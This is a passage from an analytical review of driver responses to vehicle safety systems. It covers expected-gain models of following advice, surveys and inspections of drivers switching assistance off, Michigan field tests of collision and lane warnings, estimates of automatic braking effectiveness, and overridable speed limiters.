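expected gain = *p* × *G*(choice, suggestion) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(choice, opposite suggestion)

The second term covers the cases in which the system is wrong and should have suggested the opposite. For the junction, the ratings were:

| Driver's choice | System suggests avoiding | System suggests not avoiding |
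|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Don't avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Suppose a 60% accurate system suggests not avoiding a possible collision. Following the suggestion has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2.77 + 0.4 × (−3.96), or about 0.1. Avoiding anyway has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 5.57, or about 2.4. The driver should therefore disregard the suggestion unless the system is at least about 79% accurate. If the system suggests avoiding, the driver should follow it at any accuracy above 21%. The thresholds differ because failing to avoid a real collision is rated much worse than taking needless evasive action.

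The same calculation for all three tasks gives the follow rates the model would predict if everyone had the average ratings and always chose the option with the larger gain. Each task used the two possible suggestions equally often.

| Task | Predicted at 60% accuracy | Predicted at 90% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | 50% | 100% |
| Overtaking | 50% | 100% |
| Choosing a route | 100% | 100% |

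The model correctly predicts that participants would follow more suggestions as accuracy increased in the two riskier tasks, and it explains why sensible drivers might reject some suggestions from a mediocre system. But it predicts no such increase for route choice, where there was one. It also predicts that people will always follow a 90% accurate system, and they didn't. Differences between people may explain some of these mismatches, since the ratings are averages from a separate questionnaire.

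The overtaking ratings, as published, imply that a driver should overtake when a 60% accurate system advises against it, but participants tended to avoid risky choices when accuracy was low.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people with enough time decide rationally, because the expected gain from participants' choices averaged only 15.4% below the best possible. This is weak evidence, because with a 90% accurate system, a driver who ignored every suggestion and always chose to avoid would fall only about 18% short in the collision task. A small shortfall therefore doesn't show that the driver considered the advice.

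Time pressure made choices worse. When another 54 people used a 90% accurate system, the shortfall rose from 24% with 2.5 seconds to decide to 38% with 1.5 seconds and 49% with half a second. With half a second, people followed more suggestions in the collision task and made more cautious choices in the other two. One participant reported having no time to think and pressing what the voice said. Time pressure can therefore make people follow advice more often as well as less often.

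Participants never found out whether their choices were right, so the experiment measured how people respond to a stated accuracy and provides little evidence about trust that builds up through use. Experience is a poor guide to how much to trust a system that deals with rare events. At the field-test rates, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would receive about 120 collision warnings a year, including 54 false alarms and perhaps none that prevented a crash. That driver could easily come to trust the warnings too little, but months of smooth driving with steering automation may lead the same person to trust it too much.

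### No real danger in the laboratory

The results of these experiments could be biased in either direction. Drivers may have taken less care because ignoring a warning couldn't hurt them, but they may also have responded more readily because they expected something to happen. Lees and Lee's drivers met 17 staged events in under half an hour, and each driver in Song and Wolfe's study saw 200 hazards.

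Researchers disagree about which bias is stronger. Song and Wolfe think drivers on the road would respond more slowly than their participants did, because they are less alert and rarely expect a hazard. They also suggest that drivers on the road might comply more often, because people who distrust a warning can switch it off, while participants in a psychology experiment may suspect that the warnings are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues expect real danger to make decisions worse by adding stress. In defence of simulators, Lees and Lee note that their drivers didn't brake at every alarm or neglect the road for the distracting task.

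Drivers in the simulator faced no real danger, so there is little reason to expect drivers on a real road to brake after exactly 35% of false alarms. Comparisons between groups are more reliable because every group faced the same lack of danger, but they could change too. If real danger made drivers look up at every alert, false alarms might reduce compliance less than they did in the simulator.

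### Matching the remedy to the cause

In *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS*, Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 67 papers on the limits of driver assistance and possible solutions. They distinguish deliberate disuse from unintentional misuse. A remedy for one can be useless or harmful for the other.

Many drivers disregard an alert because they disagree with it. In the simulator study *Identifying Factors that Cause Discrepancies between Human and System Hazard Perception*, every driver met braking cars that would normally set off a collision alarm, but the danger they perceived and how hard they braked varied. One remedy is to remove alerts that drivers consider pointless, starting with the ones they can't explain. Another is to match the strength of each alert to the seriousness of the risk.

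In *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*, Lee, Hoffman and Hayes tested collision alerts on 40 drivers who were handling spoken emails in a simulator. Half received graded alerts, which grew stronger with the danger, and half received a single alert only when the car ahead braked severely. In the one emergency that required braking, 3 of the 20 drivers with graded alerts crashed, compared with 7 of the 20 with single alerts. This difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14), but the graded group also kept a larger safety margin under severe braking and responded inappropriately to fewer nuisance alarms. In a second experiment, drivers trusted graded alerts more.

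Graded alerts may have done better partly because they warn the driver earlier. But they can also demand more attention. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to their cockpit alert. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when the flying task was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

Drivers may also deliberately disregard advice because they are in a hurry or want to stay in control. A driver who is late may accept that the speed limit is correct and still choose to override the speed limiter. Making the system more accurate won't change that decision, so the remedy has to make speeding harder or less rewarding, for example with a stiffer accelerator pedal or better enforcement. A driver who dislikes being told what to do may respond better to a warning with adjustable timing or volume. The experiments above offer little evidence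 about either motive, because the participants had no reason to hurry and had agreed to follow instructions.

Inattentive drivers need alerts that they can notice without looking at a screen, such as sound or vibration. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, each was involved in five of the ten crashes, but drivers found the vibrating seat less annoying. Adding a second channel has a drawback, however, since the tone made false alarms harmful in the study by Naujoks and colleagues. They recommend less urgent alerts for advance warnings, but a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a silent picture. A car that tracks the driver's gaze with a camera can reduce this conflict by warning early when the driver looks away and holding back when the driver is watching the road.

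Zhang and colleagues added beeps only in situations where their earlier results suggested that people would decide badly. Participants came closer to the best possible score than they did with beeps every time or no beeps, but only eight people took part. A follow-up that combined sound and pictures had four participants, and both trials are too small to guide design. More noticeable alerts also do little for drivers who are not inattentive, such as those who have learned how long they can leave an attention reminder unanswered.

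Drivers who misunderstand a system need a clearer explanation of what it does. In a survey that Ayoub and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents believed that forward collision warning would brake the car by itself. Such a driver might trust the warning completely and still brake too late. The display can cause misunderstanding too. In the study by Bauder and colleagues, the warning about the broken-down car showed the distance to it, but two-thirds of the warned drivers didn't notice the number changing, and some couldn't judge what it meant. All the warned drivers called the warning helpful, but 44% were still surprised when the car appeared.

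Better explanations can't correct faults in the car. Ayoub and colleagues also analysed 1,141 complaints about driver assistance from an American government database. Earlier research had concentrated on drivers' mistakes, but most of the complaints were about the vehicle. People use that database to report defects, so it contains more faults than misunderstandings. Still, some drivers who disregard an alert have learned from experience that their car's alerts are often wrong, and training them to trust the alerts more would make their judgement worse.

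## Systems that drivers switch off

Drivers can ignore a warning they no longer believe, or turn it off. In many cars, the system then stays off until someone turns it back on. To measure how often drivers turn systems off, researchers have checked the settings in parked cars and surveyed drivers. The surveys usually produce much higher figures, mostly because they count something different.

### Inspections of parked cars

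In 2016, IIHS researchers checked cars that owners had brought to dealers' service departments around Washington, DC. Lane systems, which warn or steer when the car drifts, were on in 51% of 983 vehicles. Front crash prevention was on in 93% and blind-spot monitoring in 99% (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018, *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*). Owners who had turned their lane system off were more likely than others to find its warnings distracting and unnecessary. Lane warnings sound far more often than collision warnings in normal driving, partly because many drivers change lanes without indicating.

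IIHS repeated the study in 2023. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, found lane systems switched on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles. The rate ranged from 56% to 99% depending on the manufacturer. AEB was on in 93% of the cars where they could check it.

The cars changed considerably between the two inspections. According to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), warning-only systems were the most common kind in 2016 and the least likely to be on. By 2023 they made up 1% of the sample, and most manufacturers used vibration or offered it as an alternative to sound. Nearly all models in 2016 had a button to turn the system off, but in just over half of the cars in 2023, drivers had to go through a settings menu. The choice of cars may also explain some of the rise, since the first inspection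 covered nine manufacturers and the second covered the six that accepted an invitation.

An inspection shows only whether a system is on or off at that moment, so it misses drivers who switch a system off for a single trip. Some Mazdas have a button that disables several systems until the next start, but the inspectors recorded only the permanent setting in the menu. Cox and colleagues also left out systems that turn themselves back on at every start. Only 293 cars remained in the sample for front crash prevention, because most newer models either turn it back on at every start or don't let drivers disable it.

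Cox and colleagues cite an analysis of crash data recorders from Hondas that had crashed. The share of cars with each system on was almost the same as in the 2016 inspection. If drivers who crash were much more likely to switch systems off, the share should have been lower. The comparison is rough because the analysis covered only Hondas, while the inspection covered nine makes.

Drivers can behave very differently from how they predict they will. In an earlier IIHS survey, more than 60% of drivers were open to keeping an audible speed warning on. In the 2023 inspection, the sound was on in 14% of the cars that offered it, although a visual speed warning was on in 70%. The sound is optional, so the other 86% include cars whose drivers never turned it on as well as cars whose drivers turned it off.

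### Why surveys disagree

Two Australian surveys seem to contradict each other on how many drivers turn assistance features off. A study published in August 2026 by the insurer IAG, with Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and the federally funded research centre iMOVE, found that 60% do. Another insurer, AAMI, reported one in five in *Car safety features giving Aussie drivers the ick* (2025). Pureprofile ran both surveys, IAG's in August 2025 and AAMI's in June 2025, so neither the pollster nor the date explains much of the gap.

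Most of the difference between the IAG and AAMI results could come from who answered. IAG's 2,024 respondents all drove cars with assistance systems, according to Libatique's *NRMA Insurance data shows rear-end crashes are Australia's most common collision*. AAMI's 2,007 respondents were car drivers in general, and many of them may have had nothing to switch off. If a third of them had the systems, one in five of all respondents would equal 60% of those who could switch something off. A third is plausible, since Austroads, the association of road agencies, expects 40% of Australian vehicles to have such systems by 2031. But AAMI also counted parking aids, which may be more common.

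The results also depend on how the question is worded. IAG's 60% counts anyone who switches off at least one function, according to Mulach in *Driver assistance tech can save lives*. It does not mean that the systems are off 60% of the time. IAG also reports that "almost half" of drivers turn features off regularly and that only one in three keeps the systems on by default.

The share of drivers who switch off lane keeping depends heavily on how often they must do so to be counted. Klingegård and Larsson, in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, asked 461 users of lane keeping how often they deactivated it because it made driving worse. Only 9% did so always or often, but the total rises to 45% when those who answered "sometimes" are included, and to 68% when those who answered "rarely" are added. The sample was unrepresentative, because the researchers recruited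 through Facebook and 87% of these users were men, but the total in any survey with the same answer options would also depend on which answers were counted.

European surveys from 2026 vary just as widely. trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* reports a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers. In it, 59% switched systems off at least some of the time, close to IAG's 60%, but only 19% did so frequently. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* describes a British survey of 1,350 motorists for a car dealer group, in which about 21% disabled AEB and 18% avoided lane keeping. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports an earlier British survey of 1,561 car owners, 54% of whom turned off at least one of five systems at least some of the time.

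| Source | What the figure counts | Lane systems | Automatic braking | Blind-spot monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan and colleagues | Off when inspected, 2016 | 49% | 7%* | 1% |
| Cox and colleagues | Off when inspected, 2023 | 13% | 7% | – |
| Klingegård and Larsson | Owners who don't use the system | 28% | 4% | 5% |
| AAMI | All drivers, with or without the system, who turned it off or down | 9% | 3% | – |
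| Which? | Users who switch it off at least sometimes | 42% | 34% | 30% |
| trans.info | Truck drivers who don't use it regularly | 56% | 5% | – |
| Carscoops | Drivers who avoid or disable it | 18% | 21% | – |

*All front crash prevention, including systems that only warn.

Lane systems are the least popular of the three in every row except the last. The two British figures for automatic braking are much higher than the others. Some respondents may have counted a single occasion, or confused the braking with the collision warning that comes before it.

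A fifth of the drivers AAMI surveyed had switched a system off. Of those, 45% had switched off lane systems, or about 9% of everyone surveyed. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, state that nearly 45% of drivers have turned lane keeping off, which appears to be AAMI's figure wrongly applied to all drivers.

IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports that 87% of nearly 3,500 owners said they kept their attention monitor on for most or all trips. A Which? survey found that 32% of drivers had turned theirs off. Both results can be true, because a driver who switches the monitor off once a month belongs in both groups. The useful figure for estimating crashes is the share of driving done with the system on, which none of these surveys measures directly.

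### The estimate of 7,850 casualties

For the Australian study, QUT also analysed about 100,000 police-reported collisions from Queensland and Victoria over 11 years, and found that every system reduced the type of crash it was meant to prevent. Hines reports in *New IAG study* that the largest reductions were 40% for sideswipes with lane keeping, 21% for head-on crashes with AEB and 15% for lane-change crashes with blind-spot monitoring.

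The figure for sideswipes is high compared with other research. Klingegård and Larsson cite an earlier study in which cars with lane keeping were 9% less likely to run off the road but not significantly less likely to have a sideswipe or head-on crash. If QUT compared cars with and without each system, as is usual with police data, its reductions already reflect some drivers switching the systems off, and the systems would prevent more crashes if drivers always left them on.

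Fifth Quadrant, a research firm commissioned by IAG, estimated that advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) could prevent about 7,850 of Australia's roughly 40,000 road deaths and hospital admissions a year, or about 20%. The estimate assumes that every car has these systems and that every driver leaves them on. Hines's headline includes only the second condition, describing the figure as "casualties preventable if drivers kept ADAS on". Most Australian cars don't have the systems yet, and drivers replace only about 6% of the fleet each year.

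A rough calculation can separate the two assumptions. Suppose that equipped cars account for a share *f* of driving and that their systems are on for a share *u* of it. If all driving carries the same risk and would benefit equally, the casualties due to switching off are

7,850 × *f*(1 − *u*) / (1 − *fu*)

The fraction is driving in equipped cars with the systems off, divided by all driving without working systems, whether drivers have switched them off or never had them. With an invented but plausible *f* of 0.3, switching off accounts for about 620 casualties if the systems are on 80% of the time. Even if they are on only 40% of the time, it accounts for about 1,600. Preventing the rest depends on getting the systems into more cars.

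### Systems that turn themselves back on

Some cars switch a system back on at the next start after the driver has turned it off. EU rules require this for speed assistance. Haghani and colleagues explain that lane keeping usually works the same way, because manufacturers want to meet safety regulations and keep high ratings from Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars stars for safety.

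Resetting a system to on at every start should matter most for drivers who are only occasionally annoyed by it. Suppose a driver feels like switching the system off on one trip in ten but never thinks to switch it back on. If the car remembers the setting, the system stays on for an average of nine trips and is then off for good. If the car resets it, the system is on for about 900 of the next 1,000 trips. Drivers who switch it off at every start get no benefit from the reset and have to repeat the step each time.

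The evidence for resetting is mostly indirect. Reagan and colleagues found most optional settings still at the factory default, which suggests that many drivers keep the settings they are given. Cox and colleagues found that lane systems were more likely to be on if drivers had to use a menu to disable them, so a little extra effort may also discourage drivers from switching systems off. Neither inspection compared cars that reset with similar cars that don't.

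### Penalties for annoying alerts

Making alerts less irritating would remove one of the main reasons for switching them off. In AAMI's survey, 69% of those who had turned a feature off called it annoying, distracting or too sensitive. IIHS found that lane systems were on much less often in cars from the two manufacturers that still relied on visual and audible alerts. Those cars may differ in other ways, but in the 2016 inspection, use was also higher with vibrating warnings.

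Euro NCAP has begun to take driver annoyance into account. Which? reported in advance that Euro NCAP's tests would include real-world driving from January 2026 and consider how driver-friendly the systems are. Baut (2026) reports in *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?* that Euro NCAP's development director, Matthew Avery, announced in November 2026 that cars that beep too much would be penalised from 2029. Baut points out that Euro NCAP had spent years awarding points for the same driving aids. Manufacturers can respond without waiting for a new model. Smy reports in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows* that Mitsubishi made the driver monitor in its Triton pickup less sensitive with a software update in 2024.

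It is too early to know whether the new ratings will persuade drivers to leave systems on. The ratings could also reduce protection if manufacturers respond by making cars warn later. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the British insurance research centre Thatcham Research, told Which? that a car set to intervene sooner is "inherently more insurable, but also more annoying to drive". A rating that penalises noise therefore also needs to test whether the car still responds to real hazards.

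### Training drivers

Many drivers never learn how their systems work. Only 19% of Australians who had recently taken a driving lesson or test were taught anything about them. Of the German truck drivers, 32% had received no instruction and 45% had only an informal briefing from colleagues.

QUT tested whether a supervised drive would help. According to Libatique, researchers planned to explain each feature on a test track and then set a driving task that triggered its warnings, using a Ford Everest, a BYD Atto 3 and a Mercedes-Benz GLE. Fifty people took part and tried six systems. Their trust, confidence and intention to use the systems all rose. The number who saw no barriers to using them went from four (8%) to nine (18%), leaving 41 who still saw at least one. Participants gave these opinions after a drive with an instructor, so the results don't show whether they kept the systems on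 in their own cars months later.

IAG found that drivers with high trust were twice as likely to use the systems regularly, but that doesn't prove that raising trust would increase use, since drivers may trust their systems because they work well. IAG acknowledges in its report, as quoted in *Call for driver training as high-tech safety features prove a turn-off*, that drivers "are not simply uninformed", because many have tried the systems and worry about losing control. In the QUT drives, participants complained most about lane keeping, even with a researcher there to explain it.

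Training also can't help when low sun blinds the camera, and 45% of the Swedish lane-keeping users had sometimes been unable to use the system because of glare.

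## Collision and lane warnings that get no response

Forward collision warning uses a camera or radar to track the vehicle ahead and alerts the driver when the gap is closing too fast. Lane departure warning uses a camera to track the lane markings and alerts the driver when the car crosses one without a turn signal. Even when these systems are switched on, the driver still has to notice the alert, decide that it matters, and brake or steer in time.

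Field tests in ordinary traffic show how often drivers do nothing after an alert, but it is harder to find out why, or whether their inaction did any harm.

### Two field tests from Michigan

In the University of Michigan's trial of Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS), 108 people took turns driving 16 Honda Accords for about 40 days each in 2009 and 2010. The cars had prototype warnings for forward collisions, lane departures, unsafe lane changes and bends taken too fast. For the first 12 days, the cars logged alerts silently, which showed what each driver did without them, and for the other 28 days the drivers received the alerts. *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation* (Nodine, Lam and colleagues, 2011) analysed 213,000 miles of driving and 16,915 videos of alerts.

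With the warnings on, drivers received 8.3 alerts per 100 miles. Most of these (5.8) were seat vibrations for drifting over a line into empty space, and only 0.4 were collision warnings. Drivers braked or steered within five seconds of 18% of the valid alerts. For most kinds of alert, they did so only slightly less often when the car gave no warning. Compliance was therefore far below 18% if we exclude drivers who would have acted anyway.

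Collision warnings made drivers brake sooner and harder. Drivers took an average of 0.58 seconds to brake after an audible warning, compared with 1.03 seconds after a silent one. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 12 m in the time saved. But 0.58 seconds is very little time to hear a tone and move a foot to the brake, so some of these drivers had probably begun to react before the warning.

The second test was much larger but had no video. *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) collected data remotely for about a year from 1,958 owners of General Motors cars. The median rate of lane warnings was 37.4 per 100 miles. For urgent collision warnings, it was 1.1 per 100 miles on the earliest of three timing settings. When drivers switched the system off, the cars still logged the alerts it would have given.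 These drivers took about a tenth of a second longer to brake than drivers with the system on.

That benefit is much smaller than in the Accord trial. Flannagan and colleagues excluded any braking within 0.4 seconds of the alert because it had probably started earlier, which may explain part of the difference. They also compared different people, since owners chose their own settings, whereas the Accord trial compared each driver with and without warnings.

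Warnings can also change how people drive between alerts. In the Accords, the rate of drift alerts fell by almost half once drivers could feel them. This was partly because drivers signalled more often, which prevents the alert, but they also strayed over the lane lines 21% less often. It is unclear how long such habits last. In the General Motors cars, lane alerts became more frequent as the cars covered more miles, and unsignalled lane changes caused a growing share of them.

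Most drivers liked the warnings. In the Accord trial, 82% felt the system made them safer, although a third said unnecessary warnings came too often. According to *Source References*, the US Department of Transportation's summary of the trial, 8 of the 108 drivers said the system had prevented a crash. If they were right, the system prevented one crash every 18,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash only about once every few hundred thousand miles, so the drivers would probably have avoided most of these crashes without the warnings.

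### When a driver has no need to react

Flannagan and colleagues sorted the urgent collision warnings by what the sensors detected over the next four seconds. They counted a driver as not responding if the driver was pressing the accelerator when the alert came and did not brake within three seconds. The last column below is the product of the two before it. It is approximate because the shares in the second column cover all urgent alerts, including those that came when the driver's foot was already off the accelerator.

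| Situation | Share of alerts | Drivers who didn't brake | Alerts without braking, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slowing | 19% | 19% | 4 |
| Vehicle ahead stopped | 0.4% | 24% | 0.1 |
| Vehicle ahead slower or accelerating | 31% | 54% | 17 |
| Oncoming vehicle, not in the car's path | 2% | 66% | 1 |
| Vehicle no longer ahead after four seconds | 47% | 81% | 38 |

Drivers did not brake after about 60% of the alerts. Only about 6% of these cases happened when the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, the two situations most likely to lead to a rear-end crash. In most of the others, the vehicle ahead had turned off, changed lanes or pulled away, or the driver had moved out from behind it.

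The definition also counts some real responses as failures, because drivers can respond without braking, either by lifting off the accelerator or by changing lanes to avoid the vehicle ahead. Of all the alerts, 11% ended with the driver changing lanes, though some of those drivers were probably about to overtake and had let the gap shrink on purpose.

Even when the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, few alerts were emergencies. In the four seconds after the alert, drivers slowed at an average of about 2 m/s², a quarter of the rate of hard braking. At these rates, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would receive about 130 urgent warnings, about 25 of them for a slowing or stopped vehicle. The driver would not brake within three seconds of about five of those 25, and almost none of the five would end in a crash.

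Lane alerts often sound when the driver is crossing the line on purpose. In the Accord videos, 59% of the drift alerts on motorways followed intentional crossings, such as an unsignalled lane change or a swerve around an obstacle. On other roads the figure was 34%, and another 20% of alerts came when the car had not left its lane. The camera did worst on snowy or slushy roads, where 58% of the drift alerts were false. In snow, it could mistake a white stripe between tyre tracks for a lane marking.

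Response rates also leave out many of the most alert drivers, who spot the danger and brake before any warning. The Accords gave no collision warning if the driver was already braking, which helps explain why they gave a valid warning in only 7% of rear-end near crashes. A driver who deliberately follows closely, however, may be counted many times as ignoring a warning.

The Volpe Center, a US government transport research institute, tested how many alerts a car could withhold if it judged the driver's attention by head direction. In road tests and recorded data from earlier trials, the method cut lane alerts by at least 88% and forward collision alerts by 60 to 70%. This suggests that drivers were facing forwards for most of the ordinary alerts. But a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and the system could then withhold a warning the driver needs.

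### Late responses and drivers who cannot respond

Drivers seem more likely to respond to an earlier warning, which gives them more time. In the General Motors cars, the odds that a driver would not brake were 36% lower on the earliest timing setting than on the latest. But the earliest setting also gave about twice as many alerts.

*Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running...* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2014) tested late warnings more directly. Each of 50 drivers in a simulator approached junctions where a car ran a red light from the right. In each trial, a voice warned them either five or three seconds before the expected collision, or gave no warning. Collisions were less likely with five seconds' notice than with three. Adding "from right side" to the message helped when drivers had five seconds but made collisions more likely when they had three,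 perhaps because the longer message took more time to understand.

Drivers braked in 216 of the 250 trials, and 66 trials ended in a collision. Since drivers didn't brake in only 34 trials, they must have braked in at least 32 of the 66 collisions. A vehicle log would record many of these braking attempts as responses to the warning, although they came too late or were too weak to prevent the crash.

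Some drivers cannot respond to a warning, however early it comes. Jessica Cicchino and David Zuby of the IIHS studied this group in *Prevalence of driver physical factors leading to unintentional lane departure crashes* (2017), using a US government survey in which investigators examined the causes of crashes. Of the drivers who crashed after drifting out of their lane, 34% were asleep or otherwise incapacitated. Another 13% had a less severe medical problem, were over the alcohol limit or had some other physical impairment that might have kept them from regaining full control. In crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the figures were 42% and 14%.

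By these figures, if no incapacitated driver responds, a lane warning that works perfectly for everyone else still leaves about a third of drift crashes. The share may be smaller, because a loud tone or a vibrating seat may wake some sleeping drivers. Automatically steering the car back into its lane may not be enough either, because a driver who remains unconscious will drift again. Such drivers need a car that can slow down and stop by itself.

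### What automatic braking adds

Researchers can estimate how much a collision warning depends on the driver by comparing cars that only warn with cars that also brake. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), Cicchino used police reports to count how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead. The rate was 27% lower for cars with only a warning than for similar cars without one, and 50% lower for cars that also had automatic braking. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

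If every driver responded to the warning as effectively as AEB, the warning alone would also have cut crashes by 50%. It actually cut them by 27%, which is 54% of the possible reduction. For injury crashes, it achieved only 36% of the possible reduction. The shortfall is a rough estimate of the safety benefit lost when the car relies on the driver to brake.

Disregard explains only part of that loss. AEB brakes without the delay of a foot moving to the pedal, so it can prevent crashes that even an attentive driver would be too slow to avoid. But a driver can steer around an obstacle or start braking earlier, so perfect responses could achieve more than 50%. AEB also depends partly on the driver, who can cancel it in some cars by pressing the accelerator.

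The comparison has other weaknesses. The two groups included different models with different sensors, so the cars that braked may also have been better at detecting hazards. People who choose a car with more safety equipment may drive more carefully. Cicchino compared equipped and unequipped versions of the same models and adjusted for differences between drivers, but insurance and registration records contain little information about how people drive.

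More recent data don't allow the same comparison. In *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) matched carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 US states. PARTS found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%, close to Cicchino's estimate. Every car with AEB also had a collision warning, and too few newer models had the warning alone to study separately.

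The estimated reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. Part of that rise depends on an assumption, because few new cars lacked AEB by 2020 and the analysts had to estimate how often such cars would have crashed by extending the trend among older cars. They also knew whether the factory had fitted AEB but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. The reduction was smaller in the dark, on bends, on wet or icy roads and for drivers aged 65 or over.

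Later PARTS studies found similar results. NHTSA's programme summary, *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, reports a 55% reduction in front-to-rear crashes with at least moderate injuries. It also reports a 50% reduction in all front-to-rear crashes when analysts used actual mileage, and a 48% reduction when they used quasi-induced exposure. Using mileage does not account for differences between the people who buy each car.

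### Lane warnings: predictions and results

Predictions for lane departure warning were more optimistic than the results. Eby, Molnar and colleagues (2016) reviewed several estimates in *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*. Together, these suggest that the system would prevent about 30% of lane-departure crashes, including 10 to 20% of the fatal ones, if every American car had it and every driver used it.

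In *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (2018), Cicchino found that cars with the warning had 18% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes than cars without it. The difference shrank to 11% after she adjusted for the driver's age, sex, insurance risk and other factors, so more than a third of the apparent benefit came from who was driving the cars. For crashes with injuries, the adjusted reduction was 21%.

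Much of the difference between 30% and 11% exists because some drivers had switched the warning off. If it was on in about half of the cars, as in the 2016 inspections, an 11% reduction across all equipped cars would mean about 22% in the cars with it on. This calculation is rough because it assumes that drivers who switched the warning off would benefit from it as much as those who left it on, and because Cicchino's crash types don't exactly match those in the predictions. Drivers who were asleep, reacted too late or ignored the alert could account for the remaining eight percentage points.

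Lane systems that also steer depend less on the driver. PARTS found that they slightly reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes. NHTSA estimated a larger effect on fatal crashes of this kind, which were 24% less likely in models with lane keeping assistance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 42%, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Unlike the data on automatic braking, these data do not yet show clearly how much automatic steering adds to a warning.

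### Why fatal crashes alone cannot show the risk

In *Fatal crashes involving vehicles with driver warning systems*, Gajera and Pulugurtha (2024) looked for the effect of warnings in 8,757 cases from fatal multi-vehicle crashes in the United States between 2016 and 2020. They used vehicle identification numbers to find out whether each car had forward collision warning, blind spot monitoring, both or neither, then modelled how the number of systems related to the driver, the road and the type of crash.

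Among these drivers, women were about 12 percentage points more likely than men to be driving a car with at least one of the systems. Gajera and Pulugurtha conclude that women face a higher risk of a fatal crash in a car with warnings than in one without. But the data include only cars that crashed, so the same pattern would appear if women were more likely than men to drive equipped cars.

Suppose 100,000 women and 100,000 men drive equally far, and 20% of the women and 10% of the men have cars with warnings. Without warnings, one driver in 1,000 has a fatal crash, and warnings halve that risk for everyone. The women would have 10 fatal crashes in equipped cars and 80 in other cars, while the men would have 5 and 90. About 11% of the women's crashes and 5% of the men's would involve an equipped car. A model fitted only to the crashes would link warnings with women, even though the warnings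 protected both sexes equally.

The same problem affects the finding that drink-driving was less common in the equipped cars. Warnings may help drunk drivers, or drunk drivers may tend to own older cars. PARTS was more cautious about a similar pattern in its August 2026 report. It found that cars with AEB made up an unexpectedly large share of the striking cars in front-to-rear crashes on bends and slippery roads, and treated this as a reason for further research.

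Fatal-crash records provide even less information about ignored warnings, because the equipment data do not show whether the system was on, whether it gave an alert or what the driver did next. Even with those details, the records could not show whether ignoring an alert raises the risk of a crash, because they leave out alerts that were not followed by one. At the 18% response rate in the Accord trial, for example, drivers would respond to 1,800 of 10,000 alerts and ignore 8,200. If four of the answered alerts and six of the ignored ones ended in a crash, drivers would have ignored the alert in 60% of the crashes, but the crash rate would be about three times as high after an answered alert as after an ignored one.

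Neither comparison measures the risk of ignoring a warning, because drivers respond most often when the danger is real. The alerts they respond to therefore include more situations that were already likely to end in a crash. To measure that risk, researchers would have to compare drivers who responded with drivers who didn't when the speed, the gap and the behaviour of the vehicle ahead were the same.

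## Speed advice and speed limiters that drivers can override

The evidence on how drivers respond to intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is better than the evidence for collision warnings, because researchers can study speed advice without waiting for crashes. A car can continuously log its speed and compare it with the limit, and researchers can record the same person driving with and without the system. They still have to estimate how many crashes the lower speeds prevent.

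### What happens at the pedal

An ISA system gets the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both. If it only advises the driver, by light, sound or a vibrating accelerator, the pedal controls the engine as usual, so the car slows down only if the driver eases off.

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes the overridable speed limiter fitted to 20 Skoda Fabias for trials in England. The limiter intercepted the electronic signal from the accelerator to the engine. Once the car was within 10% of the speed limit, the system calculated how much throttle would hold it at the limit. It passed on either that amount or the amount the driver asked for, whichever was smaller, so pressing a little harder had no effect. If the driver asked for over 40% more than the system allowed, the pedal vibrated. If the car went more than 2% over the limit, the system braked.

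Drivers overrode the limiter by pushing the accelerator to the floor or pressing a red button on the steering wheel. The limiter came back on when the car dropped below the limit or the driver pressed a green button. Other systems stiffen the accelerator instead, and drivers override them by pressing harder.

A limiter without an override works the same way, except that flooring the pedal has no effect. Many trucks have long had a simple version, called a governor. IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026) describes governors that hold a truck to one maximum, such as 65 mph, on every road, whereas ISA follows the local limit. Even without an override, a truck can speed when the limit drops. According to *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist*, the limiters in commercial fleets cut acceleration but don't brake, so the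 truck stays above the new limit until it loses speed or the driver brakes.

### The Leeds field trials

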